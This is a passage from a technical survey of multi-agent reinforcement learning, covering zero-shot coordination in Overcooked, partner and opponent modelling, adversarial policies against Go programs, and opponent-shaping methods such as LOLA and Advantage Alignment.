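Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. Researchers often measure it by cross-play, which means training several teams separately and then mixing their members. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the failure in cross-play to agents meeting unfamiliar situations, rather than to an inability to model their partners. The researchers trained ten agents per layout by self-play, then trained another ten that started their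 episodes from situations that had come up in mixed pairs. The second group still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not learn one another's habits.

| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score with varied starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
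| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Varied starts more than doubled the cross-play score in two layouts. Many of the original agents had failed because a partner with a slightly different route or timing put them in positions they had never seen. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, self-play scores also rose, to 269 and 184, leaving gaps of 71 and 44 between self-play and cross-play. Gessler and colleagues' claim that varied starts nearly close this gap is therefore too strong for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

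An agent can also work well with strangers without modelling them. In an example game from Gessler and colleagues, one player sees a cat or a dog and presses a button that lights a numbered bulb. The second player has to guess the animal, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals it. Guessers trained by self-play failed with new partners because each had learned about only a few bulbs. A guesser trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone, although it had learned nothing about any particular partner.

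Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Their new version, OvercookedV2, limits what each chef can see and can hide the recipe from one chef. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a layout in which only one chef sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. In OvercookedV2's new layouts, practice in more situations was not enough, and existing methods struggled most where agents had to work out a shared protocol during the episode.

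### Varied partners and explicit predictions

A common remedy is to train an agent with a population of different partners. In fictitious co-play, for example, researchers train several pairs of agents separately and save copies of them at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then train a new agent with all these partners, which differ in habits and skill.

Partners that all learned from the same reward, however, may still have much the same goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Every partner trained on the game's reward made onion soup. An agent trained with these partners then ruined the soup of a person who preferred tomatoes. Partners trained on different rewards have different preferences, so the agent benefits more from inferring each partner's preferences.

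*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that in Coordination Ring, the self-play convention suited only about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. It tested four agents with 25 people. Only one agent, which had trained on several conventions, scored higher with them than an expert human partner did.

A larger population does not guarantee that an agent will adapt to each partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, for a reward of 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. They play 16 rounds, and Bob learns the true number after each one. There are 24 ways to match the four signals to the four numbers. If Alice is equally likely to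 use any of these codes, a Bob who always guesses by the same one loses half a point per round on average, so he would do better by always passing. A Bob who passes on the first three unfamiliar signals, remembers what they meant and works out the fourth by elimination earns about 13 points.

A single agent learned to play Bob about as well as Ni and colleagues' method did when there were only a few kinds of Alice, but with more kinds it drifted towards one fixed policy that depended little on which Alice it had met. Their method groups partners by how well they play with one another and trains a specialist for each group. A separate network predicts the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the agent uses these predictions to choose a specialist. In Overcooked, this method outperformed a single agent trained with the whole population, and its advantage grew with the size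 of the population.

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied partners that are often out of sight. Their agent has a second memory, which learns to predict where the partner is and what it will do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, the agent scored 249 in an open kitchen, where the best alternative scored 165.5, and 125.8 in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the best alternative scored 77.3. In one of the other two layouts, the difference was well within the margin of error. The method also generates more varied training partners, so the predictions account for only part of the improvement.

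Yang and colleagues trained this second memory on the accuracy of its predictions and prevented the task reward from changing it directly. Switching to individual reward would therefore not remove the model's training signal, though it could change whether the agent acts on the model. Such systems show that a model of the partner can be useful, but not which rewards would lead an agent to develop one by itself.

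*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) instructed language models that write software to maximise scores with unseen partners. The models achieved the best results so far on OvercookedV2 and the card game Yokai, with feedback only from self-play. Ordinary self-play training gives the same feedback, so the improvement must come from the instruction or from what the models already knew.

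### Hidden goals

The clearest tests of modelling give agents private information that others have to infer. An early example is Self Other-Modeling, a method that Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent uses its own policy to work out its partner's goal:

1. The agent's network takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at its partner's goal, and gives a probability for each action.
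2. When the partner moves, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position. It adjusts its guess towards the goal that makes the observed move most likely.
3. It uses the new guess to choose its next action.

Suppose the agent's own network would assign stepping left a probability of 0.7 if the goal were blue coins, 0.2 if it were orange and 0.1 if it were red. When the partner steps left, blue becomes the best guess at the partner's goal.

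In one of their games, a grid contains four coins in each of three colours, and each of two agents has a secret colour. Both receive the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins the pair collects in the first agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the second agent's colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Collecting all eight coins in the agents' colours earns 32, but also collecting the four in the third colour reduces the reward to 16. The agents therefore do much better if they know each other's colour.

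Agents with Self Other-Modeling earned more than both agents with no model of their partner and agents that had learned to predict their partner's next action. The agents that learned to predict actions were correct about half the time, with five possible actions, but they did not use these predictions to choose the right coins. They collected as many coins of the harmful colour as of their partner's colour.

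Raileanu and colleagues also tested the method in a game with individual reward, where two agents compete for scarce ingredients, and in a second game with shared reward. In all three games, agents correctly inferred the other's goal in about 60–80% of episodes. These results provide little evidence about the effect of the reward, because the games also differed in other ways and the method had goal inference built in.

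### Hidden knowledge

In SymmToM, a game from *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022), agents have to track what others know. Three or four agents move around a grid, each starting with some pieces of information. They can see everyone but hear only those next to them. An agent earns reward by telling others something they do not know. Once an agent has every piece, it can return to its base for a bonus, but it then forgets what it learned from the others.

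Agents are rewarded individually and do not directly gain from one another's rewards. They still have a selfish reason to track what others know, since repeating old information earns no reward. The table gives the average reward per agent for four agents on a 6 × 6 grid.

| Agents | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 34 | 22 | 13 |
| General-purpose memory | 30 | 20 | 16 |
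| Best with a built-in estimate of others' knowledge | 40 | 31 | 26 |
| Told what the others know | 70 | 47 | 32 |
| Fixed routine | 60 | 74 | 74 |

Across all the settings tested, the best agents with a built-in estimate of others' knowledge earned 42% more reward on average than those with a general-purpose memory. But in the settings above, they fell well short of agents given the others' true knowledge. Sclar and colleagues conclude that modelling other agents' knowledge is still an open challenge.

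The agents in the last row follow a fixed routine that takes no account of what the others know. They walk to the middle of the grid, recite the pieces they know in turn until they have the full set, and then go back to their bases. With eight or twelve pieces, however, they earned more than learning agents did, even when the learning agents knew exactly what everyone else knew. A low score in SymmToM may therefore show that an agent has not learned to move and talk efficiently, rather than that it models the others badly.

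### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how well agents model one another under both individual and shared reward on the same task. The thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the interpretation of multi-agent systems as understudied, partly because few tools exist for it.

Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023), in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents with individual reward a network that learns to predict how their environment will change, and found that the network also encoded what the other agents did. Agents with individual reward can also learn to infer a co-player's strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. These results show that agents can model others under individual reward, but not whether shared reward would lead to better or worse models.

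*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of language-model agents on a shared reward and found that the agents reasoned more about one another as training progressed. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) instead varied the reward, training selfish and prosocial agents to negotiate with a community of ten others, whose identities they could see in some versions. Both kinds benefit from finding the prosocial members, selfish agents to exploit them and prosocial agents to cooperate with them. But the experiment tested how well agents exploited or cooperated with others, not how well they could predict them.

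The missing experiment would need at least two tasks, because either individual or shared reward can make a partner's type useful to know. Suppose agent B is equally likely to be slow or fast. In the helping task from the theory section, agent A can pick two apples alone or help B, which adds three apples to B's harvest if B is slow and one if B is fast. In a racing task, A can run for a tree with three apples, which it reaches first only if B is slow, or walk to another tree and pick one apple while B takes the three. The table shows how much more reward, measured in apples, A receives on average if it knows B's type. Shared reward is the two agents' combined harvest.

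| Task | Individual reward | Shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping | 0 | 0.5 |
| Racing | 0.5 | 0 |

If agents model their partners only when doing so increases their reward, those with shared reward should have better models in the helping task, and those with individual reward should have better models in the racing task. If individual reward weakens modelling in general, agents with individual reward should have worse models in both tasks.

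The partners should be fixed programs, as in the soup experiments. If they were also learning, changing the reward would change how they behaved and how much they varied. Researchers should test probes on partners that were not used to train the probes, with an untrained network for comparison. They could also have the agent predict the next state of the game and read the partner's move from that prediction, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does. Swapping the partner mid-episode would show whether the agent uses information about its partner when it acts.

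Rewards also affect where agents go, and so how much they see of their partners. An agent that always walks to the far tree may know little about B because it is rarely near B. To separate this effect from differences in memory, researchers could show the same recorded episodes to agents trained on each reward and then probe both. They should also compare agents of equal skill, because one reward may be faster to learn from.

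## Tests of opponent modelling in competitive games

Researchers can use competitive games to study how well agents with individual reward predict and adapt to their opponents, and why they sometimes fail. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' rewards always sum to zero, so individual reward cannot lower the group return. Researchers also cannot compare individual reward with shared reward in such a game, because agents would learn nothing from a shared reward that was always zero.

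### Safe play and exploitation

An agent can play a zero-sum game well without any model of its opponent. The game has a value v, which is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee against every possible opponent. An equilibrium strategy always earns at least this much. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and the equilibrium strategy plays each move at random a third of the time. The exploitability of a strategy π is how far the worst possible opponent can push its payoff below v:

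exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, σ),

where u(π, σ) is the average payoff of π against an opponent's strategy σ, and the minimum runs over all such strategies. Equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero.

However, equilibrium play does not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.25 a round, while equilibrium play earns 0. But if the opponent switches to scissors, paper loses every round. An agent that plays paper with probability w and the equilibrium strategy otherwise would earn an average of 0.25w a round against the original mix, but lose w a round if the opponent switched to scissors. If the opponent plays scissors whenever it departs from its original mix, always playing paper earns more on average than equilibrium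 play only if the opponent keeps to that mix in more than 80% of rounds.

The agent also needs enough rounds to detect the habit. After 32 rounds, this opponent has played rock 16 times on average, compared with 10.7 times for an equilibrium player. The difference is about two standard deviations, so a shorter record could easily mislead the agent.

Self-play may give an agent little reason to learn to model its opponent. Once its copy plays the equilibrium strategy, every move earns 0 on average, so predicting the copy does not increase the agent's reward.

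Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, tested agents in matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 programs, most from competitions held around 2000. Some programs are very simple, such as one that always plays rock. The strongest, Greenberg, uses many predictors of its opponent's next move and plays whichever reply would have done best so far.

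| Player | Average return per match | Loss to its worst opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 9 |
| Q-learner trained against another, remembering 1 round | −531 | 995 |
| Q-learner trained against another, remembering 10 rounds | −1 | 9 |
| PopRL, trained against the 43 programs | 258 | 11 |
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |

Random play has an exploitability of zero, so its loss of 9 is due to chance. The Q-learner with the longer memory was about as hard to exploit as random play and earned about as little. Giving other learners a memory of 100 or 1,000 rounds did not help them much either. PopRL earned far more by training against opponents with exploitable habits, even though the payoffs were the same.

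### Training against one opponent

An agent that trains against a single opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's habits, but it may learn nothing else. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to play air hockey. One agent trained only against a program supplied by competition organisers. Another trained by self-play against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents, to which Orsula regularly added new versions of the agent.

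| Match | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Single-opponent agent against the supplied program | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the supplied program | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Single-opponent agent against the self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

The two agents had the same reward and learning algorithm, so the choice of opponents caused the difference. The algorithm trained each agent on imagined sequences of play. Orsula had hoped this would prepare the agents for unfamiliar opponents, but it did not.

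Orsula also found a failure that the reward did cause. When the reward was +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, agents kept the mallet near the centre of the table to intercept the puck, and often conceded goals to unfamiliar opponents. Reducing the reward for scoring to two thirds made them defend more. Orsula then varied the reward to train aggressive, balanced and purely defensive opponents for a new agent to practise against.

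The two causes are harder to separate in Pommerman, a game in which up to four players try to blow one another up. In *Know your Enemy*, Weil, Czech and colleagues (2023) trained agents against a weak hand-written program. One agent raised its win rate from 80% to about 90%, but it increasingly stood still and waited for its opponents to make mistakes. Weil and colleagues expect this strategy to fail against better players. They suggest adding rewards during the game or training with more varied opponents, but did not test which would work.

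### Adversarial policies

An agent that beats many opponents may still lose to one trained to beat it, called an adversarial policy. To train one, researchers freeze the victim's policy and let the adversary learn by playing against it. The frozen victim is a fixed part of the environment, so the adversary can learn with an ordinary single-agent algorithm.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play against old versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversary with less than 3% as much training as the runner won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

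The runner did better when it could not see the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues replaced its view of the blocker with a fixed typical position, it won 99% of games against the adversary but lost 78% of games to the normal blocker. The runner had therefore learned to use its view of an opponent, but in a way that failed against the adversary. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

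Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the improved runner, these won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a similar weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary won over 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo but lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo usually predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

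The adversary had an excellent model of its victim because, when it searched possible continuations, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo had also learned to predict its opponent's next move, as an additional training task, but it learned this from games against itself and did not use the predictions to choose its moves.

Self-play had apparently given KataGo too little experience of positions where a ring is in danger, much as self-play in Overcooked left agents unprepared for situations that new partners created. This inexperience mattered more than KataGo's lack of knowledge about its opponent. A strong human sees the danger to the ring whoever is playing, and a perfect equilibrium player would save the ring without any opponent model. Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo's training did not reach one.

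### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions that the attack produces. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions, but after further training it won 47% against the same version, even when that version searched much more. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other defences. The last column shows how much the defender searched for each move, and KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions.

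| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small regions of the board, with a transformer. The transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional design was probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. They did not train a Go program against a more varied population to test this.

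The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games in the table won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Each round of defensive training also worked well against the attacks it included, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

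### Leagues and memory

Past selves provide some variety, but the humanoid runner had trained against old versions of its opponent and was still easy to beat. A league adds more variety by maintaining a population of opponents with different strengths. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league that included agents dedicated to finding weaknesses in the others. A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing ones and adds it to the population.

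*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained by such methods in a two-player game with one trained in a single-player setting. The league and PSRO agents were generally harder to exploit, but an adversary eventually learned to beat each of them more than half the time. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that larger populations bring diminishing returns, and that a limited budget can leave their members poorly trained.

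A league of strong players also gives an agent little practice at exploiting weak ones. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) modified a poker agent that had trained in a league of its best past selves. They gave it a memory of earlier hands against the same opponent and added weak opponents to its training, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. The original and modified agents both still aimed to win as many chips as possible.

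In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, the new agent won about 1.1 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand from these weak opponents, while the league-only agent won about 0.5. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the new agent, its winnings fell to 0.54, so training against varied opponents was of little use without a memory to tell them apart. When it could see the earlier hands, the new agent won just as much from weak opponents it had never met, and came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player.

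This is good evidence that an agent with individual reward can learn to recognise an opponent's habits and act on them without a separate component for this. Hiding the memory is a somewhat unfair test, since the agent had learned to rely on it, but the result was about the same for the league-only agent, which had no such memory. The experiment is weaker evidence about opponents that adapt in return, because nearly all the test opponents had fixed strategies.

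### Explicit opponent models

DRON (Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network, 2016) was one of the first systems to combine deep reinforcement learning with an explicit opponent model. One network learned Q-values, and a second learned about the opponent from hand-picked features. The system combined their outputs to estimate the value of each action. Later systems put both parts into one network.

Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (*BRExIt*, 2022) measured what an opponent model adds to expert iteration, a training method related to those used in the strongest Go programs. In expert iteration, a tree search chooses moves, a network learns to imitate the search, and the search uses the improved network to decide which moves to examine. The search normally assumes that the opponent plays as the agent would. BRExIt instead uses a model of the actual opponent on the opponent's turns.

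Hernandez and colleagues trained agents to play Connect4 for 48 hours each and compared their final win rates. An agent that searched with its opponent's true policy had an over 97% probability of doing better than one trained by plain expert iteration. The probability was about 90% when the agent searched with a model learned from the opponent's play. An agent that learned to predict its opponent but did not use the predictions in its search usually did worse than one trained by plain expert iteration.

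More accurate opponent models did not clearly improve play. Hernandez and colleagues trained some agents' models on the opponent's full move probabilities and others only on the moves it made. Agents given the probabilities predicted the opponent better, but with the BRExIt algorithm their win rates did not differ significantly from those of the other agents. The agents faced the same opponents in training and testing, so the experiments show faster learning against known opponents but do not test whether agents can adapt to new ones.

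An agent can play worse when its model of its opponents is inaccurate. In Pommerman, one of Weil and colleagues' agents won 91% of games when its model closely matched its opponents. In another version of the game, where the opponents behaved somewhat differently from the model, the agent won 66% and drew most of the rest. Weil and colleagues suggest that it overestimated its opponents and played too defensively.

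### Diplomacy and the need for allies

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a good result. Suppose three players, A, B and C, each name one of the others. If two name each other, they gain 1 each and the third loses 2. Otherwise everyone gets 0. A and B always naming each other is an equilibrium, and self-play could easily settle on it. But if A joins a group in which B names C and C names A, A gets 0 by naming B and would get 1 by naming C. Even in this zero-sum game, A needs to know who is willing to be its ally.

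Diplomacy is a much larger game of this kind, in which seven players compete for control of Europe. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, self-play led to an equilibrium very different from human play. A single agent trained on human games lost badly against six DORA agents, and a single DORA agent did no better than average against six human-like agents.

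*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) introduced a successor, Diplodocus, which started from a policy that imitated human games and stayed close to it during self-play. In simplified form, each player chooses a policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ),

where u(π) is the player's own expected payoff, τ is the human-like policy, and D measures how far π departs from it. A high λ keeps play close to human habits, and a low λ lets the agent pursue payoff more freely. Training used a range of values. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating.

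Diplodocus still did not receive the other players' payoffs, so fixing DORA's difficulty with human-like players did not require a shared reward. DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself, and human games gave Diplodocus the conventions that those copies lacked. The penalty changed what the agent maximised, but it made play more human rather than more generous. Diplodocus also used this calculation to predict the other players' moves, which gave it a model of how people typically play, but not a separate model of each player.

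## Experiments with learning rules that take other agents into account

In the prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner's gradient has no term for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. Opponent shaping adds this term without changing the reward. If individual reward were enough to cause defection, changing only the learning rule should not reduce it.

### LOLA's extra term

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such rule, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), which is its return after the partner's next update. The derivation has three steps:

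1. The agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. The partner's update is then Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is a step size and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂.
2. If the update is small, it changes the agent's return by about Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁. The agent's new objective is therefore V₁ + η(∇₂V₂ · ∇₂V₁).
3. The agent differentiates this objective with respect to its own parameters, treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant.

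The result is the gradient

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains when its partner's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the partner learns.

The extra term does not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner's gradient is −1 − p, where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. If the agent cooperates more, its partner learns to defect faster, so LOLA lowers p more than ordinary learning does. To teach its partner to cooperate, an agent needs a policy that responds to what the partner has done.

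Suppose, then, that the agents play two rounds. To keep the calculation short, let agent 1 always defect in the first round and agent 2 always defect in the second. Agent 2 cooperates in the first round with probability q. If it does, agent 1 returns the favour in the second round with probability r, and otherwise it defects. The expected returns are

V₁ = 2 + 4q − qr and V₂ = 2 + q(4r − 1).

The ordinary gradient for r is −q, because agent 1 loses a point by returning the favour and has no later round to regain it. Two ordinary learners that start with q and r at 0.5 therefore stop doing each other favours and end with 2 points each. LOLA's extra term for r is η × (4 − r) × 4. With η at 0.1, this is initially 1.4, so the gradient is +0.9 instead of −0.5. Agent 1 learns to return the favour, which makes cooperating worthwhile for agent 2, and each agent ends with 5 points. With η at 0.01,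 the extra term would be only 0.14, and r would still fall at first. The outcome can therefore depend on how fast the agent assumes its partner learns.

### LOLA's results and assumptions

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner −3. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They ran each kind of training 50 times with exact gradients and 50 times with gradients estimated from play.

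| Learners | Play consistent with Tit-for-Tat | Average reward per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Ordinary, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Each agent had an individual reward, so the learning rule caused the difference. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover Tit-for-Tat in this game.

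LOLA also raised both agents' rewards when only one of them used it. An ordinary learner earned −1.54 per round against a LOLA agent, compared with −1.99 against another ordinary learner. The LOLA agent earned −1.28, so it had steered its partner towards cooperation and gained more than its partner did.

The LOLA rule takes a lot of computation because it needs second derivatives, and in its basic form it needs direct access to the partner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the partner's policy from its actions. In their experiment with the game Coins, a less accurate model of the partner led to less cooperation. LOLA agents with direct access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate the policy did so about 60% of the time. Ordinary learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately.

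LOLA's central assumption, that the other agent is an ordinary learner, fails when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also push agents away from outcomes that would otherwise be stable. To address these faults, COLA makes the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and SOS, according to *LOQA* (2024), blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

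### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape a partner, without simulating its updates. They assume that the partner maximises its own return and is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values. A Q-value includes later rewards, which depend partly on what the agent does later. The agent can therefore make a partner's action more or less attractive by how it behaves afterwards.

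Policy-gradient methods commonly weight each action by its advantage, which is how much better the expected return is after that step than the average from the same state. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ.

- A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage at step t, as in ordinary learning.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's earlier advantages, with older ones discounted more. It is positive if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far.
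- A²ₜ is the partner's advantage at step t, which is positive if the step was good for the partner.
- β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the agent is in the third round, and its advantages in the first two were 2 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the sum is 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52. Cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. With β at 0.3, the value that Duque and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, the modified advantage is

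−1 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 2.52 × 3 ≈ 1.04.

Ordinary learning would make cooperation less likely here, but Advantage Alignment makes it more likely. If the first two advantages had been −2 and −1, the modified advantage would have been about −3.04, and the agent would have learned to cooperate even less than an ordinary learner would.

A shared reward also gives weight to the partner's advantage, but that weight is fixed and positive. In Advantage Alignment, the weight depends on how the partner has behaved, so the agent can retaliate. Duque and colleagues compared the two in a negotiation game where two agents divide items, each worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Agents trained by PPO on individual reward demanded as much as they could of every item. PPO agents with a shared reward did well with each other, but agents with individual reward exploited them, and they never learned to retaliate.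 Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by an opponent that always made the highest demand.

The method requires more information than the agent's own reward. The partner's reward isn't added to the agent's, but the algorithm trains a second value function on it to calculate A²ₜ. Duque and colleagues made the value of every item public in the negotiation game because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO.

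The rule also does not help agents that already defect every time. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as a sign of stability, but mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Agents therefore have to learn to cooperate while their behaviour is still partly random.

Duque and colleagues also tested the method in Harvest: Open, where apples regrow only near other apples. Five copies of an agent shared the orchard with two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scored 0 and a specially trained greedy agent scored 1, the method's best of ten training runs averaged 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94.

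The agents' behaviour depended heavily on β. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At β = 1, each agent guarded a bush, zapped visitors and ate with moderate restraint. At β = 2, agents moved between bushes and left some apples on each. This gave the highest group return, but greedy agents could exploit these agents. The score of 1.63 came from the agents that guarded bushes, so the test favoured agents that could defend themselves over those that were best for the group.

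With more than two agents, the formula adds up the advantages of all the other agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses this version. Other researchers have applied Advantage Alignment to language models.

### Extortion and cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) explains why shaping can lead to cooperation. It distinguishes naive learners from learning-aware agents. Naive learners update their policies between episodes and consider only the current episode. A learning-aware agent observes a long series of episodes during which its partner learns, and maximises its own total return over the whole series.

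Extortion earns the most reward against a naive learner. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner gets −1. The extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 if its partner cooperated in the last round, and never if its partner defected. A partner that always defects soon earns nothing, whereas one that always cooperates earns about 0.43 per round and the extorter about 1.29. A naive learner therefore learns to cooperate, although it receives only a third as much as the extorter. The learning-aware agents found policies close to such strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012.

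Two extorters do badly together at first, because with the strategy above both will eventually defect in the same round, and neither will cooperate again. But each extorter rewards its partner's cooperation, so each can raise its own return by cooperating more. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, both became cooperative.

Learning-aware agents have to learn to extort naive partners before they can learn to cooperate with one another. They did so in groups that included both types, but groups with only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection, because no agent could observe how another's policy changed in response to its own behaviour.

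This account also explains when LOLA works. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. If it simulates only a few updates, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, so the agent gets some practice against another extorter as well as against a learner. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few updates, but with 20 updates each tried to extort the other and both earned little. Adding more of the ordinary gradient improved the result.

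To use this idea with neural networks, Meulemans and colleagues had to correct how an agent gets credit for influencing its partner. A naive learner typically updates on a batch of parallel games. In a batch of 16 games, one action has only about a sixteenth of the influence on the update, but the update changes the partner's behaviour in all 16 games that follow. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to reward from the current game, so the benefit of shaping the partner has too little effect on what the agent learns. With this weighting corrected, agents in a mixed group learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, while the same networks trained with M-FOS defected.

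The learning-aware agents were paired with naive learners in 75% of their training games and had to infer from play which kind of partner they had. They extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another. In a small two-player version of Clean Up, they got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by M-FOS. Extortion can therefore raise the group return while dividing it unfairly, to the disadvantage of whoever owns the weaker learner.

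Most of this evidence comes from two-player games small enough to train on many times. *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (Willi, 2026) describes Shaper, a method that extended opponent shaping to grid games with longer episodes. Shaper finds its policies by evolutionary search. Meulemans and colleagues used a policy gradient instead.

### Cooperation from varied opponents

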